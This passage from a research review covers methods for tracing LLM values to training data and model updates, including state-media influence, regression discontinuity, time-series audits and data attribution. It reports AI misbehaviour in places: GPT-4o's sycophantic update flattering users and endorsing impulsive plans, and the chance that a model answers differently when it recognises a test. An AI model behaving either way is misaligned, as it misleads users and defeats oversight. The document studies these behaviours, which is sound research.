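Later text can also end up in a corpus unnoticed. Liu's first attempt dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model could continue a list of emperors' reign names past 1840. After cleaning, later translations still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of Kocur's corpus of Polish text up to 1918.

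Liu measured knowledge, but the same design would work for values. A researcher could take a corpus that stops before an event, add only text about the event, and train several models with and without the added text.

### Moral attitudes across periods

Researchers have rarely measured moral attitudes in models from different periods. *ProgressGym* (2024) did so with nine models, one for each century from the 13th to the 21st. It scored each model on a morality test and calculated how similar the models' score profiles were. Some groups of values changed gradually, with occasional sharp shifts or returns to earlier positions. The models were very similar across all nine centuries on moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care and fairness.

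This is weak evidence that moral foundations stayed the same for eight centuries. The models started as copies of Llama 3, a modern model, and were then trained on each century's text, so they may have kept modern attitudes. The study also compared profiles by cosine similarity, which tends to be high when all scores are positive. For example, the profiles (5, 4, 4, 3, 2) and (3, 4, 5, 4, 4) have a similarity of 0.94, even though the value that ranks first in the first profile ranks last in the second. The authors later trained a second set of models to try to capture historical values better.

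An older method measures moral change in the text itself. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used word embeddings from successive periods, which represent each word by the words that appear near it. The paper traced whether words such as "slavery" and "democracy" had moral associations, whether these were positive or negative, and which moral concerns they involved. This could help a researcher choose events and topics for a study of vintages, but it measures associations between words rather than how a model would answer a question.

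### Why ordinary generations are harder to compare

Most comparisons across time involve commercial models, whose developers change much more than the cut-off. A newer model has usually been trained on later text, but it may also be larger and have had different post-training under a different company policy. If a developer releases one model a year, each with a later cut-off, then the cut-off, the release date and everything else that improved steadily rise together. Any disposition that grew steadily over the same years will correlate with all of these, and with the rising share of controlled outlets that Li and colleagues found, whether or not state media contributed to that disposition.

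Adding the release year to a regression rarely solves this. Suppose the share of some kind of text has a correlation of 0.99 with the year. The regression then has almost no cases in which the share changed and the year did not, so the standard error of the text's estimated effect is about seven times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

Better comparisons use models whose release dates and training cut-offs don't move together. If two models share a base model but were released a year apart, any difference between them must come from post-training or later, not from newer pretraining text. If a developer releases two models together, with the same post-training but different cut-offs, comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the pretraining text.

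Comparing a historical model with a modern product raises the same problem. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, randomly assigned 240 people to use either GPT-5.5 or Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on pre-1930 text. People who used Talkie became less inclined to think that past societies were more moral than today's. This is a sound estimate of how the choice of model affected people's views, but it doesn't show that the 1930 cut-off was responsible. The researchers acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off.

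### Regression discontinuity

Regression discontinuity uses a different kind of cut-off and can provide much stronger evidence. It applies when a score, called the running variable, decides which units receive a treatment. Units just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, so a sudden jump in the outcome there is probably an effect of the treatment.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, the tokeniser study mentioned earlier. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model processes it as one token. If not, the model may process it as two, such as "he" and "llo". Simply comparing pieces inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because those inside are more common.

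The usual algorithm builds the vocabulary one piece at a time. It repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, joins them into a new piece, and stops when the vocabulary reaches a preset size. By running it past that point, the team learned which pieces would have come next. The running variable γ is a piece's place in this order, and the cut-off K was 32,000 in the main experiment. The estimand is the jump at the cut-off:

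$$\psi = \lim_{k \to K^-} E[Y \mid \gamma = k] - \lim_{k \to K^+} E[Y \mid \gamma = k]$$

where Y is the log-probability that the model gives to the piece's characters, averaged over the contexts in which they occur. The first term approaches the cut-off from inside the vocabulary and the second from outside. Because few pieces lie exactly at the cut-off, the team fitted a line with a jump in it to a window of 5,000 pieces.

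In a model with 57 million weights, the average log-probability at the cut-off was −7.72 for pieces with their own token and −10.60 for pieces without one. This gap of 2.88 means that having its own token made a piece's characters about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million weights, the gap was about 1, which makes the characters about 2.7 times as probable. The main estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 pieces in the window but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Fitting curves instead of straight lines gave similar results.

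The design is convincing here because someone fixed the vocabulary size in advance, without knowing how well the model would predict any piece. However, the estimate applies to pieces near the 32,000th place and may not hold for the most common words.

### Could a data filter serve for values?

Developers also use cut-offs to choose training text. A developer might use a classifier to score every web page for quality and keep those that score at least 0.50. Pages at 0.49 and 0.51 would be nearly alike, but the model would train only on the ones at 0.51. Comparing the two groups would give a good estimate of how training on a page affects the model's ability to predict it.

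A jump at the cut-off does not necessarily mean that the model's dispositions have changed. Training on angry articles about immigration may make the model better at continuing them without changing its own answers on the subject. If those answers do change, the jump cannot show it, because it compares individual pages and the model does not have a separate attitude for each page.

A usable filter would have to include or exclude whole topics, languages or institutions, so that a researcher can measure attitudes separately for each one. In an invented example, a developer drops every topic whose pages have an average quality score below 0.50. The model's agreement averages 44% on topics that score from 0.45 to 0.50 and 52% on those that score from 0.50 to 0.55. Within each band, agreement rises by 0.6 points for every 0.01 of quality. The midpoints of the bands are 0.05 apart, so this slope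 accounts for 3 points of the 8-point difference and leaves a jump of 5 points at the cut-off.

Imprecision is a serious problem. If agreement varies between similar topics with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each band contains 20 topics, the simple difference between the bands has a standard error of 2.5 points. Estimating the slope from the same topics doubles the standard error to about 5 points, as large as the effect. Reducing it to 2 points would take roughly 130 topics in each band. Lesci and colleagues had thousands of word pieces near their cut-off, but few developers filter hundreds of topics in this way.

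The developer must also not have adjusted the cut-off to keep or remove particular topics. Even a precise result would apply only to borderline material. Mildly unpleasant text that just fails a toxicity filter may have a very different effect from the extreme text the filter is meant to remove.

### One model, two languages

Asking one model the same question in two languages avoids the problem of calendar time, because the developer, the weights and the release date are the same for both answers. The training text behind the answers differs because different institutions produce the web pages in each language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used this contrast in a set of six studies.

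The widest-ranging study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The team asked two GPT models and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both the national language and English. A judge model saw both answers in the same language and chose the one more favourable to the country. In countries with less press freedom, the national-language answer was chosen more often. In those with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the national-language answer was less favourable.

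The calculation resembles difference-in-differences, with languages in place of dates. Suppose the national-language answer wins against the English one 65% of the time in countries with little press freedom and 45% of the time in countries with a lot. Comparing the two answers removes the effect of any knowledge or opinion about the country that the model expresses in every language. The remaining 20-point gap shows how the influence of language varies with press freedom.

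To check whether some languages produce warmer answers about everything, the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original pattern remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. It also held with five other measures of media control, and when the analysis treated questions about the same country as related rather than independent. The differences were much smaller for questions about leaders, particularly for Claude.

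These checks rule out several measurement problems, but countries with little press freedom also differ from other countries in many ways. The team calls the result correlational. The other five studies look for the mechanism in a single country, China.

### Following Chinese state media into models

If state media shapes these answers, it should be in the training data. Waight and colleagues collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an official app. They searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long stretches of wording shared with these articles. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Two research assistants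 checked borderline matches and judged 86% and 95% of the pairs to involve copying.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so counting pages by site misses most of the copies. Li and colleagues counted this way in another corpus and found that state outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages.

A public corpus may differ from the data companies use, so the team also tested commercial models for memorised text. It gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models therefore probably trained on state media, but the test doesn't show that this changed their answers.

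The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative, because it suggests that the government's wording and framing matter, as well as the choice of events.

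The experiment also affected answers in other languages, most of all those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. English answers shifted too, and this interference can make the gap between Chinese and English answers smaller than the full effect.

Two audits looked for the same pattern in commercial models. In the first, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a judge model compared answers to a larger set of questions, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China between 68.8% of the time, for Claude Sonnet, and 88.2%, for Claude Opus. The second audit instead used 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping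 or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers worded their questions.

Outside politics, the team tested whether a national institution has more influence when its language is spoken mostly in one country. They asked models in 56 languages when children should receive vaccine doses for which national advice differs from American advice. GPT-4o gave the country's own schedule an estimated 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8% when 98% did. This supports the role of language with a question that doesn't involve opinions of a government.

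### What a language comparison leaves open

The experiment shows that state media can change a model, but not how much it has changed commercial ones. One of the paper's referees objected that companies mix such text with neutral and critical material, whereas the Llama model was given only state articles. At the share found in CulturaX, 6,400 matching documents would be spread among about 390,000 Chinese documents, as well as text in other languages. The articles also came near the end of the Llama model's training, when new text tends to have the most influence. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. Mixing the articles into a full pretraining run at a realistic share would be a better test.

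It is also unclear what would have replaced the state's text. Without government control, Chinese newspapers might have been more critical, but they might also have printed patriotic articles voluntarily. Unscripted news cannot show which would have happened, because it also came from state-controlled outlets.

Post-training could also contribute. If a company's efforts to make answers balanced work best in English, answers in other languages would stay closer to the pretraining text. The slant would still come from that text, but its size would depend partly on the company's choices. Researchers could test this by asking an open model the same questions before and after post-training.

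The percentages are easy to misread because they measure how often one answer is more favourable, not how much more favourable it is. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100%, while one with a few extreme answers might score only 55%. Scoring each answer separately on a fixed scale would show the size of the difference.

Comparing models from different countries makes the causes harder to separate. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a government can influence a model directly as well as through its training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that a developer's region affects its choice of data, languages and moderation policies at once. Waight and colleagues largely avoided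 direct influence by the Chinese government by testing American models. They also found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, but that difference combines direct government influence with the influence of training text.

Adding dates to the language comparison would control for fixed differences between countries. If a government took over its country's main news sites in a given year, a researcher could train models on web pages from before and after the takeover, then compare the change in the models' answers in that language with the change in the languages of similar countries whose press stayed independent. The best cases would be languages in which state media makes up a large share of the web, such as Belarusian, where Li and colleagues put it at 7.8%. Their data set could supply the articles but not the date of the takeover,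 because it gives each outlet a single label for all years.

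## Using changes to deployed models

Because an update to a chatbot happens on a particular date, anyone with an account can ask it the same questions before and after. This lets outsiders study deployed models, the ones behind products people use, without seeing their weights or training data. But an update may change the weights, instructions and filters at once, often without notice.

### Interrupted time series

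An interrupted time series compares repeated measurements before and after a dated change. The researcher asks fixed questions every day and uses the earlier answers to predict what the later ones would have been without the update. The usual model is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t-\tau) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where Y is the outcome on day t, τ is the date of the update, and D is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ the jump at the update and β₃ the change in slope afterwards.

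Suppose a model's agreement with a policy rises by 0.2 points a day for 30 days, from 40% to 46%. It then jumps to 53% at an update and keeps rising at the same rate for another 30 days. The average is 43% before the update and 56% after it, but only 7 points of that 13-point difference come from the jump, and the other 6 come from a trend that began before the update.

The jump also includes the effects of anything else that happened that day, so the design needs a comparison series that the update did not affect. If another company's model jumped by 2 points that day, perhaps because both models search the web and retrieved the same news, subtracting those 2 points lowers the estimate to 5.

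*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) followed five chatbot configurations for 30 days. Twice a day, each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 American presidential actions from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day, with identical prompts, differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the actions each day. If so, keeping both the order and wording of the questions fixed would remove this additional noise.

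On 27 September 2026, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat product. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and on each of the 16 days after the move it was lower than on any of the 14 days before. The move almost certainly caused such a sharp drop. The drop is weak evidence about training, though, because Mistral had also replaced a mode that ran on its Magistral reasoning models with one whose model it doesn't name.

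Smaller steps need more care because they may be ordinary variation between runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model and should find no difference. Outsiders can't be sure that a deployed model is unchanged, so two runs in quick succession are the nearest substitute. If such runs often differ by 3 points, a 3-point step isn't evidence of an update. A newer version may also recognise the repeated questions as a test more often, which could change its answers even if its values are the same.

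The dates chosen for an interrupted time series can partly determine its result. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of the method to 137,154 posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, and let the trend in each topic change only at the dates of twelve major model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But this restriction ties every change in trend to a release, even a change caused by a news story a few weeks later. The paper does not claim that the releases caused the changes, and it measures what users post, which can change while the model stays the same.

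### Synthetic controls

A single comparison model may have a trend of its own. A synthetic control is a weighted mixture of several unaffected models that imitates the affected one. The researcher picks the weights that make the mixture follow the affected model most closely before the update:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{t<\tau}\Big(Y_{1t} - \sum_{j} w_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

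where Y₁ is the affected model's score and j runs over the unaffected models. The mixture's score after the update then stands in for the counterfactual. In this invented example, the entries are percentages of requests refused:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated model | 30 | 33 | 33 | 47 |
| Model A | 42 | 48 | 42 | 50 |
| Model B | 26 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
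| Model C | 61 | 56 | 51 | 46 |
| 25% A and 75% B | 30 | 33 | 33 | 35 |

The mixture matches the updated model exactly in the first three weeks, so the estimated effect is 47 − 35 = 12 points. Model C gets no weight. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of all three models would give 15.7 points, because C was already falling.

A perfect match over three weeks can easily be luck, so a real study would ideally include dozens of measurements before the update. Researchers also run a placebo test on each unaffected model. With only three such models, the updated model's gap would be the largest of the four by chance one time in four. Getting that probability below 5% requires at least 20 unaffected models.

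The unaffected models must also be stable, which is hard to guarantee. On five days in September, both effort settings of Claude Opus 5 in Vasilyev's series gave markedly more neutral scores, with no documented change, so one setting could not have served as a control for the other. Claude Sonnet 5 also seems to have run in a different configuration on six days that month. All of these days preceded Mistral's change, so three of the four possible comparison models for Mistral were unstable in the period that would determine their weights in the comparison.

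### Steps with and without a known cause

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger series for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They questioned 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the presidential election and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. With 32 questions on other subjects, this made 12,638 prompts.

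Answers to 158 of the election questions, such as one about the debate over healthcare before 2024, should not depend on current events. Answers to the other 415 may change as the campaign develops. A shift in the first group of answers suggests that the model changed, while a shift in only the second may reflect the news if the model can search the web. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could not affect their answers without an update.

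The team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it was from the average of that model's answers to the same question over the whole study. In the models without internet access, this distance shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI replacing the May version with the August version under the same name. The other two shifts have no known cause.

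The step on 3 September is puzzling because it appears in several Claude and GPT models, and competing companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day. One of the models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team queried under a dated checkpoint name that should have kept its weights fixed. A change in the researchers' own software could produce a shared step. The study's Perplexity model also changed that day, though Cen and colleagues don't connect that change to the step. But Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no step, so the cause cannot be something that altered every model's answers.

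A sudden change in this measure may have little to do with values. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict how men and women would vote, and afterwards it still declined, but in slightly different words. The mid-October change in GPT-4o with web search may have occurred because more answers reached the study's length limit.

The measure can also miss a change. If a model switches from one answer to another halfway through a study, both answers are equally far from the average, so the chart would show no step. In this study, an update around 17 September could have gone unnoticed for this reason. Measuring the distance from the first week's answers would avoid the problem.

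### Grok 4 on the web and through the API

People can use many models through both a website and an API, an interface for other software. If an update affects only one of these channels, the other can serve as the comparison series.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement starts from accepted ideas about kinship and ends with the unsupported claim that migration erodes an evolutionary benefit of ethnic cohesion. These are the average ratings from Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI:

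| | 27 October – 3 November 2025 | 8–11 November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 33.2 | 71.0 | +37.8 |
| API | 24.8 | 24.8 | 0 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 37.8 − 0 = 37.8 points. The website's ratings ranged from 10 to 92 in the first period (standard deviation 30.6) and from 70 to 75 in the second (standard deviation 2.0). The update made the ratings higher and much more consistent.

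Each API average comes from 20 to 30 runs. The paper doesn't report how many website runs there were in these two periods, but it reports 15 for some later tests. With 15 runs in each period, the estimate's standard error would be about 8 points, nearly all of it from the scatter in the first period's ratings. With five runs in each, it would be about 14 points.

If xAI had retrained Grok 4 on new data and used the new weights for both the website and the API, the API rating should have changed too. It didn't, so the cause was probably specific to the website, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). The timing supports this. On 7 November, between the two measurements, Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The company published no documentation.

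A general change in scoring, such as higher ratings for every statement, is unlikely given the results for two control statements. Throughout the study, every model rated a statement of accepted evolutionary theory at 95–100 and a refuted statement at 0–5.

A change in which model the website used would also fit the data. Later in November, the team tested a variant, Grok 4 Fast, through the API, and it gave a rating of 70 in all 20 runs, almost the same as the website's new average. If the website had been sending requests to several models and then began sending them all to Grok 4 Fast, its ratings would have been scattered at first and then settled near 70. That would still be a change in the website's configuration, but the high rating could come from how xAI trained Grok 4 Fast.

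With only one measurement before the change, researchers can't check whether results from the website and the API had been moving in parallel. Later results suggest that they often don't. In November, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 71.7 on the website and 74.8 through the API. By February 2026, the API average was 75.0, but on the website the model answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs.

The estimate also comes from a single prompt. More runs would make it more precise for this statement, but testing whether the website's answers had become more accepting of pseudo-science in general would take dozens of statements.

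### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and reversed the update within days, so the reversal provides a second change to study. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

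OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that users' stored memories made the problem worse in some cases.

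The rollback is informative because few other causes would appear with an update and disappear with its removal. A change in what users talked about, for example, would have had to begin and end on nearly the same days. The update as a whole therefore very probably caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company published no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI also introduced the new system prompt before the rollback, so any improvement on Sunday night came from the prompt, not the old weights.

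Repeated reversals would be stronger evidence, and Vasilyev recorded some by accident. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cut-off than usual and wrote longer comments. Both returned to normal for one day in the middle of this period and then changed again, which a gradual trend could not explain.

Reversing a whole update cannot isolate one reward signal or data set. In this invented example, the entries are percentages of sycophantic answers from four versions of a model:

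| | Old data | Fresher data |
|---|---|---|
| Old rewards | 10 | 12 |
| User ratings added to the rewards | 14 | 30 |

Rolling back the full update lowers the rate from 30% to 10%, so the joint effect is 20 points. Adding user ratings to the old version raises the rate by 4 points, but removing them from the new version lowers it by 18. Both figures correctly measure the effect of the ratings, but in different recipes. Someone who tested the two changes separately and added their effects would have expected a rate of 16%, not 30%. Similarly, OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

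Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, so it may already have some of these versions. It could run a sycophancy test on those without further training.

OpenAI also had data from an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model before launch. The test measured whether they liked it, and they did. If OpenAI assigned those users at random, scoring the models' answers to both groups for sycophancy would have given an experimental estimate of the whole update's effect.

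### Updates that reach everyone at once

When a company updates a product for every user on the same day, there is no untreated group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, proposes a design for this situation. Its main outcome is how often people use the product rather than how the model behaves, but studies of either outcome have to account for the advertising and press coverage that arrive with the new model.

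The design relies on differences in how good a version is at different tasks. Each user's exposure to quality is

$$Q_{it} = \sum_c w_{ic}\, q_{c,v(t)}$$

where w is the share of user i's earlier activity that went to task c, and q is the quality rating for that task in version v, the one in use at time t. Tribbia then subtracts the average exposure of everyone on the same version. Comparisons are therefore between users of the same version, which removes the effect of publicity that reaches them all equally. The shares come from the first seven weeks and stay fixed, because users may move towards tasks that an update has improved.

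Tribbia tested the method only on simulated data, with 100,000 users and a true effect of 1.0. The method's estimates were 0.81 to 0.88, or 1.02 after a correction for noise in the shares. Using current shares instead of the earlier ones gave an estimate of only 0.62.

The simulated ratings also show a weakness in the method. If coding and creative writing were the only two tasks, it would mostly compare coders with writers, who may differ in how much they use any chatbot. The rating for coding rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and the rating for creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. Exposure therefore rises from 3.36 to 4.28 for a user who spends 80% of the time on coding and 20% on writing, and from 2.93 to 3.90 for a user with the opposite habits. The two gain almost the same amount, but the coder's exposure is about 0.4 higher in both versions. Tribbia adjusts for earlier engagement, but acknowledges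 that different trends among such groups would violate the method's assumptions.

If the developer disclosed how much new data it used on each topic, a study of values could compare topics instead of users, with the amount of data as the dose. This comparison would remove the effect of a new system prompt that shifted the model's answers on every topic equally, but it would also remove any change in the model's general disposition.

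### What developers would have to disclose or stagger

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audits of deployed models expire, because providers change infrastructure, safety filters and default settings behind a fixed model name. Regular monitoring can detect such changes. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes testing for shifts in the answers to fixed prompts on sensitive topics. AI Watchman, a system that *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) introduces, tracks refusals using more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages. Tracing a shift to training requires information that only the developer has:

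| Disclosure | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| A new version name for every change to weights, prompts, filters or routing | Other changes close to the update |
| The time at which each interface and group of users received the update | A wrong treatment date |
| System prompts, filters and reasoning settings before and after | A change in configuration that looks like an effect of training |
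| Data and rewards added or removed, with amounts by topic | Several training changes under one name |
| Continued access to the old version | Drift in the researcher's own software or judge model |

Reasoning settings are on the list because of an experiment in which Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even if three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A company that turned off reasoning to save money could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour that originated in training done months earlier.

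If the old version is still available, a researcher can question both versions on the same day, which removes calendar time as a confounder. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares answers about abortion from Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 is no longer available, so researchers can't put new questions to both. The stored answers are still useful because they can show a change between versions that doesn't appear in the average if refusals count as neutral.

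Disclosure is not enough when several parts change on the same day. The developer would also have to stagger them, as in this invented release:

| Days | Weights | System prompt | Agreement with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Old | Old | 40% |
| 15–28 | New | Old | 49% |
| 29–42 | New | New | 52% |

If nothing else changed, the new weights added 9 points and the new prompt another 3. This is still only one update, however many days the researcher measures. It would be better to give the new weights to a random half of accounts first, because the other half would show what happened without them on the same dates. Mistral moved its users in phases from 14 September 2026, so someone with accounts in several phases could have made a similar comparison. That comparison would have been fair if the order of the phases was unrelated to how people used the product.

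The 9 points would still be the combined effect of all the training that differs between the old and new weights. To estimate the effect of one data set, the developer would have to train a second version from the same starting checkpoint, replacing that data set with neutral examples, and randomly assign users to the two versions. A company that already runs A/B tests would need little more than one extra post-training run.

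## Comparison with data attribution

Data attribution scores each training example for its estimated influence on some behaviour of the model. These scores can help a developer who has the budget for one extra training run narrow down which data to leave out. Olmo 3's DPO stage alone has about 260,000 pairs to choose from. Data attribution is the main alternative to quasi-experiments for tracing a model's values to its data, but the two approaches estimate different quantities.

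### Removal and the influence function

The most direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the behaviour changes. Scoring all of Olmo's pairs this way would take about 260,000 training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual substitute, the influence function. Statisticians devised it in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

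Suppose training minimises the average loss L over n examples, and one example z counts slightly more than the others, by an amount ε:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Setting ε to −1/n removes the example. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction. A small ε tilts the loss and moves the minimum, and differentiating the zero-slope condition shows how far. The influence of z on a behaviour φ is

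$$I(z) = \frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the example's loss changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. Its inverse converts ∇L(z) into a change in the weights, and the gradient ∇φ converts that into a change in behaviour. Removing the example should change φ by about −I(z)/n.

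In an invented example, a model has a single weight θ, which is its level of agreement with a policy, and four training examples have target levels of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on an example with target z is (θ − z)²/2, so training settles on the average target, 4. Here H is 1, and if φ is the level of agreement, the formula reduces to I(z) = z − 4. The example with target 10 has an influence of 6, so removing it should lower agreement by 6/4 = 1.5. Retraining on the other three gives an average of 2, which is a fall of 2. The estimate is too small because the formula treats removal as a tiny change, but this removal takes away a quarter of the data.

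The main difficulty in real models is the size of the Hessian, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. The derivation also assumes that training ends at an exact minimum, which is rarely true of large models.

### Gradients at checkpoints, and activations

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by following the training run itself. Each update on an example z moves the weights against its gradient, which also changes the loss on a test answer z′. Their method, TracIn, adds up these changes at saved checkpoints c:

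$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{c} \eta_c \,\nabla L(z,\theta_c)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_c)$$

where η is the learning rate. A positive score means that training on z made the test answer more probable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using gradients from only a few checkpoints can make the scores less accurate.

In the one-weight model, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 changes agreement by 0.1 × (z − θ). Suppose the saved checkpoints have θ = 0 and θ = 3, and each represents one update. The example with target 10 then has a score of 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.7.

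| Target of the example | Estimated change if removed | Actual change if removed | Sum over checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | −2.00 | +1.7 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +0.1 |
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | −0.1 |

Training on the example with target 2 raised agreement on balance, because the model started at zero. Removing the same example and retraining also raises agreement, because its target is below the final average. An analyst using the last column would conclude that the example promotes agreement, while one using the third column would conclude that it reduces agreement.

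Activation-based scores are cheaper. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers average them over answers that show a trait, subtract the average over answers that don't, and use the difference as a direction v for the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare two such scores for a training answer y to a prompt x:

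$$\text{vector filter} = v\cdot a(x,y), \qquad \text{projection difference} = v\cdot\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

where a is the average activation and y′ is the answer the model would have written itself. If a training answer measures 5 along a sycophancy direction and the model's own answer already measures 4, the vector filter gives 5 but the projection difference gives only 1, since the answer has little new to teach.

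Kowal's team also combined the two approaches in a method called Concept Influence, which keeps the influence function but takes φ to be the activation along v instead of the loss on one answer. They did this because influence on a single answer tends to be higher for training examples with similar wording, whatever trait they show. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference, and nearly 20 minutes with either kind of influence function, not counting the time spent approximating the Hessian.

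### Two kinds of estimand

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence as a causal estimand that depends on three choices: the behaviour B, the change made to example k, and the training process that follows. It is

$$I(k) = E\left[B(\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}) - B(\theta)\right]$$

where θ is the actual model and θₖᶜᶠ the counterfactual one. This has the same form as the effect of a change to a recipe, but the change concerns a single example. In the one-weight model, the gap between −1.5 and −2 is an approximation error. The disagreement in sign between the last two columns is not an error, because the columns have different estimands. In an image classifier small enough for exact calculation, Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the ranking after a single update and the ranking when the model fully adjusts to a tiny change.

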